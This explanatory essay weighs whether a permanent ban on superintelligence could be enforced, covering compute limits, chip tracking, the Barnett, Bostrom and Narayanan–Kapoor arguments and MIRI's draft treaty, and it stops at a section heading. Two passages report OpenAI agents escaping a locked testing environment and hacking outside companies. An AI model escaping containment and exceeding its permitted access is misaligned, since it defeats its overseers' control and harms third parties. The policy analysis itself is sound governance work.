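# Enforcing a Permanent Ban on Superintelligence, and the Dangers of the Enforcement

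## What a permanent ban on superintelligence would have to control

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they aim to. Many researchers think that a superintelligence that pursued aims its makers never intended could permanently take control from humanity, and that human extinction could follow. Some of them conclude that nobody should build superintelligence for a very long time, or ever.

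A permanent ban on superintelligence would need an enforcer able to stop rich companies, rival governments and, if the technology became cheap enough, small groups working in private, for as long as the ban lasted. People fear extinction partly because it would destroy everything humanity might still become. A government that nobody could ever remove would destroy much of that potential while leaving people alive. So would a civilisation that froze its own development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this outcome permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Enforcing the ban might therefore cause much of the loss it was meant to prevent.

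How long the restraint lasts matters a great deal. A pause is a halt meant to end, either on a set date or once stated conditions hold. Indefinite relinquishment means not building superintelligence, with no fixed end date and, in the extreme case, forever. A pause whose conditions are never met is in effect a ban. Biologists who halted some recombinant-DNA experiments in 1974 resumed them fairly soon. Laws against human reproductive cloning have no end date, and few politicians seem eager to add one.

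### What an enforcer could take hold of

Engineers build a modern AI by training a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than by programming its abilities line by line. The largest networks have trillions of parameters, and an automatic procedure adjusts them repeatedly until the network performs better. The computing work this takes is called compute, a word also used for the chips that do it. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the usual benchmark for AI chips, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. At that rate, the same training would take more than a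 century on one chip but only weeks on a few thousand.

Capability also depends on algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the procedure that trains it. Algorithmic progress is the discovery of methods that reach the same capability with less compute. A rough way to combine the two is to multiply them:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency of the method

Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency doubled every year. After ten years, a training run could achieve what once took about a thousand times as much compute (2^10 = 1,024). If an enforcer set a training threshold, an amount of compute above which developers may not train at all or may train only under supervision, and did nothing else, developers could legally train better models every year by staying just under it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to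 halt progress towards superintelligence, and it restricts research as well as hardware for this reason.

Chips are the easiest thing to control. They are expensive, specialised and made through a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can hope to count them. The count is usually in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one H100, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Most people don't own that much hardware, so they would never notice such a regime. A country can still get around chip controls. Within a year of Washington restricting advanced chips for China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, as Muhammad Amir recounts in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. That case is only a partial guide, because China was the target of those controls and had never agreed to them.

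An enforcer could also leave the chips with their owners and regulate the training runs. This is harder because the same hardware does both training and inference (running an AI that has already been trained), so inspectors have to work out which one the chips are being used for. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that can do some of the checking.

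A ban would also have to control research, which means limiting what scientists may study and tell one another. A new training method can start as a page of mathematics and a small experiment, then spread through a paper, a lecture or a conversation. Scher and colleagues want these limits to be as narrow as possible and point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, but a weapons physicist still needs fissile material, which is much harder to obtain than the computer an AI researcher needs.

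A permanent ban would also have to control the use of existing AI systems. Most proposals would let people keep using them, but if current systems can do a good part of AI research, people could use them to continue the banned work. Open-weight models make this harder to prevent because their developers have published the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy, and no authority can recall the copies. Even a model that stays on its developer's servers is hard to restrict selectively. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, and it pointed out that the vulnerability at issue could already be reproduced in rival systems.

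### Joy, Kurzweil and the first round of the argument

The debate over whether such a ban is tolerable began before today's AI systems existed. Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment" in an essay for Wired (2000). He was worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the last of which included machines more intelligent than people. Joy argued that all three could copy themselves and that knowledge alone might be enough to misuse them. He thought defensive shields were either unworkable or as dangerous as the threat, so the remaining option was to give up the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

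Joy argued that nuclear technology had been simpler to control because its civilian and military uses were reasonably separable and radioactivity made tests detectable. The newer technologies were thoroughly commercial. He expected verification (checking that parties to an agreement comply) to resemble the regime for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", with inspection of computer networks as well as laboratories and strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He added that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes more difficult to tell from legitimate work, a rule of thumb that applies well to AI.

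Joy's hopeful precedent was the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, followed by the 1972 convention against them. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Joy's *Wired* essay also recalls a plan that failed outright, a 1946 American proposal to the United Nations that nations hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

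The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers but not the remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that abandoning broad fields would push the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He also doubted that anyone could abandon one field in isolation, because many unconnected projects were leading to nanotechnology through miniaturisation. In later writing he added that only a totalitarian system could enforce relinquishment on that scale. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a philosopher's contribution to the dispute, likewise says that Joy's policy would bring authoritarian control and still fail to achieve its purpose.

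Kurzweil did accept some restraint, though. He supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment, and he wanted the police to back it up with computer-assisted surveillance. Kurzweil said he and Joy differed over the granularity of relinquishment, which is still a good description of the dispute about AI. A ban on superintelligence sounds fine-grained because it forbids only one kind of machine. Whether it stays fine-grained in practice depends on how much of chip-making, research and ordinary computer use the enforcer has to police to enforce it.

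### Who asks for what

Public demands have become much more specific since 2000, and mostly more modest. The strongest one with wide support is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* from October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton all signed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among the signatories. The organisers' polling found 64% agreement, against 5% for the status quo, as the blogger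 thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. That result deserves some discount because the statement's sponsor ran the poll and because agreeing with a one-sentence principle didn't commit respondents to anything.

This is a pause under the definitions above, because it has conditions for ending. But the statement sets no deadline and doesn't specify who would enforce the pause or decide what counts as consensus. If researchers never agree that superintelligence can be safe, the signatories have asked for indefinite relinquishment, even if they intended only a pause.

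The people building AI want something milder. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In the full text, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Press accounts tended to describe the letter as a call for a slowdown plan, which is about right, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories' stated reason is competition, since no company or country wants to slow down alone.

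OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and in August a US congressman, Josh Gottheimer, announced his support (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). One tally put the signatories at only about 4% of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with almost 10% at Anthropic, though senior people signed at a higher rate. The signatories disagree about where pacing should lead. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wants the world to have the option of a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, promised to "fight to ensure we don't pause forever".

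Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the letter in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He had in mind perhaps an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports, and he said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. His plan begins with outside evaluators working permanently inside AI companies, moves on to common standards among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at global coordination. He also thinks that refusing to build AI harms people, either by denying them cures or by leaving the technology to authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei (2026) discussed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part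 2* and argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, a view that gives him little reason to want a permanent ban.

Governments have been even less receptive. The commentator Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The two governments did agree in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI, where they can discuss limits, but the agreement does not commit either to any. Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, doubts that even a conditional slowdown could survive this mistrust, because each side would have to give up ground now without being sure that the other was not cheating. He adds, apparently correctly, that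 few credible people want to freeze all AI everywhere and for ever. A permanent ban on superintelligence is narrower, but it too has few open advocates. It matters mainly because several more popular positions could turn into it.

### Too weak to last, or too strong to trust

A ban that covers only large stocks of chips and large training runs would barely affect ordinary people, and it might work for some years. But as hardware and methods improve, a forbidden system might eventually need no more equipment than a legal business owns. Defection, meaning breaking the ban secretly or openly, would then take few resources, and one success may be enough to defeat the ban's purpose.

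The enforcer can respond by monitoring smaller machines, then research, then researchers. Each extension makes the ban harder to break and gives the enforcer more power over everyone else. Bostrom has imagined an extreme version in which every person wears a monitored camera. Officials with that power could use it against political opponents as easily as against rogue programmers, and a permanent ban would always give them a reason to keep it. Scher and colleagues propose far less than this, but still concede that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". They judge the risk smaller than on the present course.

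So a weak ban may fail, and a ban strong enough to last may itself be dangerous. Whether a ban can avoid both problems depends on what equipment superintelligence needs. If it will always need a conspicuous industrial plant, many measures could enforce the ban without threatening anyone's freedom. If it will one day run on equipment that millions of people own, there could be no such measures left, and this might happen after the ban had worked well for thirty years.

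## The view that a lasting ban needs a global police state

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that keeping advanced AI unbuilt for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. He was writing about legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He put the chance of society imposing such restrictions at between 10% and 50%. By advanced AI he meant systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thinking. This threshold is lower than superintelligence, but an enforcer trying to prevent superintelligence would probably have to stop developers near this threshold.

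Barnett's first premise is that a country would have a lot to gain by breaking the ban. AI that can replace human workers would in effect enlarge the country's labour force, and many models of economic growth predict enormous wealth as a result. Within a decade, the country might be richer than the rest of the world combined.

Barnett's second premise is that governments fail to stop one another from pursuing much smaller gains. Most governments would like to keep taxes on capital from falling too low, but any country that undercuts the others attracts their money, and tax havens have survived several international attempts to close them. Barnett infers that a ban on AI would last only if an authority above states kept them from leaving it, and that creating this authority might mean war with the countries that refused to join.

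Barnett derives the need for policing from his third premise, that training keeps getting cheaper. He estimated, based on how much computing the human brain does, that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Anyone could then copy the trained system cheaply and perhaps run it on a consumer device. Physics doesn't rule this out, since the brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts. His figure is a guess about what very good methods might one day achieve, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute and still can't do most human intellectual work.

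Barnett calculates that even if a ban made computing hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress in chips could cancel the increase in about a decade. An enforcer who tried to make chips scarce would therefore also have to stop chips from improving and stop people from finding better training methods. Barnett thinks those methods come mostly from small experiments and freely shared papers. Suppressing them would mean monitoring people on a scale no government has attempted and policing what most people regard as free speech.

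His critics sometimes understate how much he hedges this conclusion. He calls it uncertain because it depends on how well humanity can coordinate, and he doesn't accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He is also undecided about a brief pause. He agrees that a global AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state, and he would accept the police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent.

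In 2023 Barnett thought the evidence fell well short of that. The arguments for catastrophe seemed abstract to him, and GPT-4, then the leading model, appeared to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult does. This is now the most dated part of his case. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provided the kind of evidence about real systems that he had found missing. It doesn't show that a catastrophe is imminent, but his exception now seems more likely to apply.

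Barnett also expects the damage to outlast the ban. East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification, and he thinks the distrust and corruption of a worldwide police regime could likewise persist after governments allowed AI again. He cites Bertrand Russell as a warning. Russell, a well-known pacifist, decided after 1945 that the West should threaten Moscow with nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government. He thought his reasoning was sound at the time, but later changed his mind.

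The same year, Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, objected that governments were unlikely ever to agree on a global pause that achieved its advocates' goals, and that if they did, the institutions enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. On tyranny she mostly refers readers to Barnett. She adds a description of the ban that governments would more probably adopt, which only some countries would join.

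Such a ban would give countries outside it a reason to invest in AI, because they would have a chance to overtake everyone else. The researchers who cared least about safety would move to laboratories in those countries, or stay at home and rent foreign hardware over the internet. As the outsiders caught up, the members would have to drop the ban or threaten force. Belrose points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a halt, had already written that governments should be prepared to bomb an unauthorised data centre. She does not find the ban on chemical weapons reassuring, because she expects AI to offer a far larger military advantage than chemical weapons do.

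### Bostrom's urn and the freedom tag

Barnett illustrates the policing with a scenario from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about dangerous inventions in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mildly harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, so humanity's strategy amounts to hoping the urn contains no black ones.

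Nuclear weapons turned out to be a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. A government could close the physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but some of the banned physicists would work out why, and some people would hide their glass and batteries. In his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant police raids.

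The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn does contain a black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is his name for the present world order, which has three relevant features:

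- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives. Many act for money or power, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

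Bostrom considers four ways to make such a world stable: restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. He expects little from changing motives. If one destructive person were enough to cause a disaster, having fewer such people would not help unless there were none. Since nobody knows how many a given black ball would require, he guesses that halving their number might cut the overall risk by only 5% or 10%. He expects even less from giving up technological development in general, because that would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and would be so harmful that the resulting permanent stagnation, described earlier, would itself be an existential catastrophe.

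People who oppose a ban on superintelligence sometimes borrow this conclusion, but it doesn't directly apply, because Bostrom is talking about stopping all technology. He says it can be sensible to avoid particular dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bombs easier to build while only slightly reducing the price of nuclear energy. He would also like to slow dangerous technologies so that protective ones arrive first. A ban on superintelligence could fit this description. To show that the ban would cause stagnation, an opponent would have to argue that humanity can't reach technological maturity without superintelligence, or that the enforcement would spread to most of science.

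That leaves policing and governance. To show what very intensive policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone must wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, a human "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and other monitors watch the officers.

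Bostrom calculates that the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its GDP if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year. He thinks the system might even save money by reducing ordinary crime. Encryption wouldn't protect people from it, because the cameras would see whatever they typed. This matters for a ban on AI research because most of that research happens on computers.

Bostrom claims only that a world that wanted a general ability to survive black balls would need this kind of policing, together with effective global governance. Headlines often say that he recommends it, but his paper gives no verdict on whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and he chose the Orwellian name deliberately. After a TED talk on the subject, he told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" (*Mass surveillance could save us from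 extinction, claims Professor*).

He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end if a harmful ideology captured a world government. Even a system that the authorities built but kept switched off would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can operate it, but leaves open how well that would work in practice. But he also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

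In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen calls this an extreme solution and suspects that there are alternatives, though he doesn't yet know which is most promising. He also asks whether a surveillance system could catch preparations for a catastrophe while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the average East German, yet technology companies have done less harm with such knowledge than he would have predicted in 2000. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no competition, so he thinks designers could make obvious improvements. This is an idea for a research programme, and the comparison with Apple is limited because nobody could leave a worldwide monitoring system the way a customer can leave Apple.

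The freedom tag is also meant to solve a particular problem, that too many people can cause mass destruction. In a footnote, Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence in a different category, where a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something dangerous. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. His remedy for this kind of danger is global governance. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help, and notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on strong modern states with firm control over their own populations.

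As long as only governments and giant companies can build superintelligence, Bostrom's analysis doesn't imply that ordinary people would have to wear cameras. Barnett's third premise changes this, because as training gets cheaper, superintelligence becomes more like the bomb made of glass and a battery. In one respect it would be harder to police than the bomb, since many ordinary people would like a machine that makes them rich, while hardly anyone wants to destroy a city.

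### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect the controls to become oppressive, though they start from very different beliefs about AI. They think it will spread fairly slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and they regard catastrophe from an uncontrollable AI as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 paper for Columbia University's Knight Institute, argues against nonproliferation, which they define as any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models.

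Their reasons overlap with Barnett's. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, governments can easily afford the training, and malicious users will ignore licensing rules. Monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training costs fall, so keeping the restrictions effective would take "increasingly draconian measures". They also consider nonproliferation brittle. If everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw affects everyone who uses them, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if somebody leaks a powerful model, a country that had relied on keeping such models scarce would have few other defences.

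They would rather invest in resilience, meaning a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Against biological attacks, this could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Against hacking, it could mean paying people to report software flaws and using AI to find weaknesses in hospitals and power grids before criminals do. These measures work regardless of who built the AI, and they don't require monitoring programmers.

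Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026) extends the argument. They point out that even nuclear nonproliferation has required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. They say AI has no such physical bottleneck. Rivals can match the best models within months, so an enforcer who began by restricting chips would have to restrict open-weight models next, then online access, and eventually what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of strong controls to say in advance where they would stop.

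History suggests that escalation isn't inevitable. In the 1990s the US government restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive branch decisions eventually undid the restrictions. By contrast, the surveillance powers the FBI gained after terrorists began using dynamite became a normal part of government.

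The largest training runs need advanced chips, which only a few factories make, so the uranium comparison is too strong as stated. A better version is that this limit on AI keeps loosening. The compute needed for a given level of AI has fallen by roughly half every year or two, while the uranium needed for a bomb has never fallen that fast. The Knight Institute essay makes roughly this point when it warns that one breakthrough in cheap training could upset the whole system of controls.

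Resilience is a weaker answer to superintelligence than to the misuse of ordinary AI. The Knight Institute essay concedes that if future AI is a superintelligence, nonproliferation is appealing and may even be necessary, and that some resilience measures, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, after which the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would no longer hold. Many people dispute that forecast. But anyone who wants a permanent ban already believes something close to it, and screening DNA orders won't reassure someone who fears a machine that can outsmart the people doing the screening. Narayanan and Kapoor give that person good reason to expect enforcement to get harsher, but they don't offer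 a substitute for the ban.

### Which premise carries the weight

In Barnett's argument, a world government and a police state follow from different premises. If cheating is very profitable and states can't restrain one another, a lasting ban needs strong global governance. An international authority could provide this by monitoring only large data centres and chip factories, without monitoring private citizens. The police state follows only if training becomes cheap enough for small groups, so that conclusion depends mainly on the third premise.

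The premise that costs will keep falling is also the one a ban would affect most directly. Costs have fallen while large companies have spent huge sums improving chips and training methods, and a ban that closed the biggest projects would presumably slow both kinds of improvement. The enforcer could limit improvements in chips by controlling a small number of factories, without watching individuals. Training methods are much harder to control, because a few people with modest equipment can go on improving them. If those people could make enough progress to reach superintelligence, Barnett is largely right about what a permanent ban would involve. But if new methods work well only when they are tested on very large machines, the enforcer could leave small computers alone for much longer.

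The tax-haven comparison supports the second premise only weakly. Havens cost other governments money, but they don't threaten anyone's survival, so no government has had much reason to stop them by force. Bostrom's Cold War example is better. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them, yet after decades of effort they achieved only limited disarmament, and he estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. He also mentions a success, the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

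The first premise also leaves out a condition. A country gets rich from breaking the ban only if it can control the superintelligence it builds, and supporters of the ban think it probably can't. A government that agreed with them would expect cheating to endanger its own country, so it would have no reason to cheat. But a ban also has to restrain governments that disagree, and one determined sceptic with enough hardware might be enough to defeat it.

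Even if all three premises hold, a permanent ban might be impossible rather than dangerous. Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI policy, replied to Barnett that people and states would almost certainly let AI development resume before they accepted totalitarian rule. In that case the ban would lapse, and advocating it would add little to the risk of tyranny. Barnett answered that totalitarian government is not unusual, since Germany, the Soviet Union and China all had it in the last century and about a quarter of humanity lives in closed autocracies today. These examples show that countries can become totalitarian, but they are much weaker evidence that the whole world would do so together to keep a technology banned.

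Barnett thinks that either reading counts against advocating an indefinite pause, and Belrose makes both objections explicitly. It is reasonable to raise both, but the more likely governments are to give up when enforcement becomes oppressive, the less likely the ban is to produce a tyranny. Someone who is nearly certain that the ban would collapse can't also treat a global police state as its probable result. Governments could also build most of the surveillance and the ban could still fail. This may be the most realistic danger, but neither Barnett nor Belrose estimates how likely it is.

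How far governments would go probably depends on what frightens them. Bostrom expects that after easy nuclear weapons had destroyed a few great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such clear evidence, he thinks, the will to take strong preventive action might never appear. By the same reasoning, governments would be most willing to build a police state to control AI after an obvious near-disaster, which is close to the one case in which Barnett would accept one. Barnett's objection is strongest if the fear is mistaken, or if the police state remains long after a real danger has passed.

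## The view that a narrow, verified agreement would be enough

Matthew Barnett expects a police state because he expects training to become cheap enough for small groups. The most detailed plan for stopping superintelligence tries to prevent this by halting large training runs and the search for cheaper methods while a few companies and governments still own most of the hardware. The plan is a draft treaty of fifteen articles, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett (a different Barnett) and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded. They presented it the next year at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

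Scher and colleagues want a worldwide treaty because they think anything smaller would cause only a short delay. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but everyone else was free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore propose that the two countries lead a coalition and press the rest of the world to join. A technical agency would run the inspections and update the limits, under a council whose first members would be the American and Chinese governments.

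The authors don't claim that either government wants this now. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade them. They reject resilience, the alternative Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, because some attacks that AI makes possible may be cheap to carry out and nearly impossible to defend against.

### The limits on training

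The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and supervision, and smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Many of those are open-weight models, which no authority can recall, but inspectors could still stop anyone from improving them substantially.

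Developers have already trained models with more compute than the top limit allows. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B about five times. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using all of these models, but nobody could train their successors.

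Setting the limit this low leaves a margin for error. Existing models trained with over ten times the permitted compute are not superintelligent, so someone who slightly exceeded the limit using 2025 methods would produce a chatbot less capable than current ones. The margin shrinks as methods improve, so the treaty would let the agency lower the limits. In an emergency, the agency's director could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

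Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the compute used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training, and waiting until afterwards may be too late. They therefore limit compute, a crude substitute that inspectors can measure. The treaty softens this limit by letting the agency exempt projects it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so enforcers would not have to prove intent.

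### Finding the chips

None of this is enforceable unless inspectors know where the chips are. The treaty therefore requires every group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity to be in a monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are linked by very fast connections, or work together over a network.

The number comes from a simple calculation:

training time = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per chip per second)

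Scher and colleagues assume that each H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP a second in practice. The table gives the resulting training times and the date by which they expect authorities to have registered all groups of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
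| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | never |

Somebody with 16 unmonitored H100s could within a week do training that legally requires supervision, but would need two years to reach the banned level. MIRI considers this slow enough to be safe with current methods. It also wants to leave ordinary people alone. It compares 16 H100s to the cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, and estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A hobbyist would not reach the limit by accident, because doing so would mean connecting something like 50 to 160 home computers.

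Smaller groups of chips are also much harder to find. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily locate a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. The treaty text requires each country to find and consolidate every covered group within 120 days, yet their timetable allows two years for the smallest ones. The two-year estimate is more believable, and it means every member would be in technical breach for much of that period.

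Owners would first have to declare their chips. Authorities would check the declarations against manufacturers' sales records, satellite images, electricity use and interviews with the people who build and maintain data centres. Governments could also pay owners to hand chips over, and would protect whistleblowers. Smuggled chips are the hardest to find because their sales records are missing or false. The authors estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. They insist on finding old chips, even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

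New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines they require, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally buy chips from one another, while outsiders would normally get none. The rules for chip-making machines are stricter because a country that joined the treaty, built factories and then left could keep producing chips for much longer than the few years a chip stays useful.

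### One data centre under the agreement

Suppose a company owns a data centre with 20,000 H100s and uses them to run a chatbot that it finished training in 2025. In the terminology of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the chips sit with memory on circuit boards called accelerators, several accelerators make up a server, and racks of connected servers make up a cluster.

On the first day, the company declares the site. National officials and foreign inspectors arrive to make sure nobody removes chips, and they begin recording the chips' type, quantity and serial numbers and how they are connected. The company keeps the building and everything in it. Inspectors then install tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic.

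The company keeps its chatbot online but declares what its chips are doing, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. Inspectors could also require slower connections between the chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so this would make large-scale training impractical but leave the chatbot running.

Inspectors have to be on site all the time. The 20,000 chips could reach the banned level in about 14 hours, so an annual visit would be nearly useless.

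Now suppose the company wants to train a model to read medical scans, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP. It has to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each agree in writing. They can examine the data under supervision but can't take any of it away. The training would take about 40 minutes, far less time than the paperwork, although the agency could make approval routine for medical work.

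The company also wants to improve its chatbot with another 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training. The treaty forbids this, because the limit for models that already existed is 10^23 FLOP. The company can still write better instructions for the chatbot, since that doesn't change its parameters. When chips wear out, the company gives 14 days' notice before moving them, and the register counts them as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

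Next door, a design studio has one server with eight H100s and a dozen gaming computers, and nobody inspects it. A university across town has 24 H100s, so it must move them into a monitored facility, but it still owns them and its researchers can use them over the internet. Some of those researchers might also have to give interviews about their work under the treaty's research rules. People who only use the chatbot would notice little change, except that it would never get much better.

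This is very different from Bostrom's freedom tag, because the cameras point at machines. The most obvious drawback is for the company, which must let inspectors from a rival country examine its code and training data. Scher and colleagues admit that secrets could leak. Leaks would be a bigger problem at military data centres, so the proposal would allow fewer foreign visits there and rely more on automated checks, leaving rival governments with the weakest evidence about the sites that worry them most.

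### Inspections, sanctions and force

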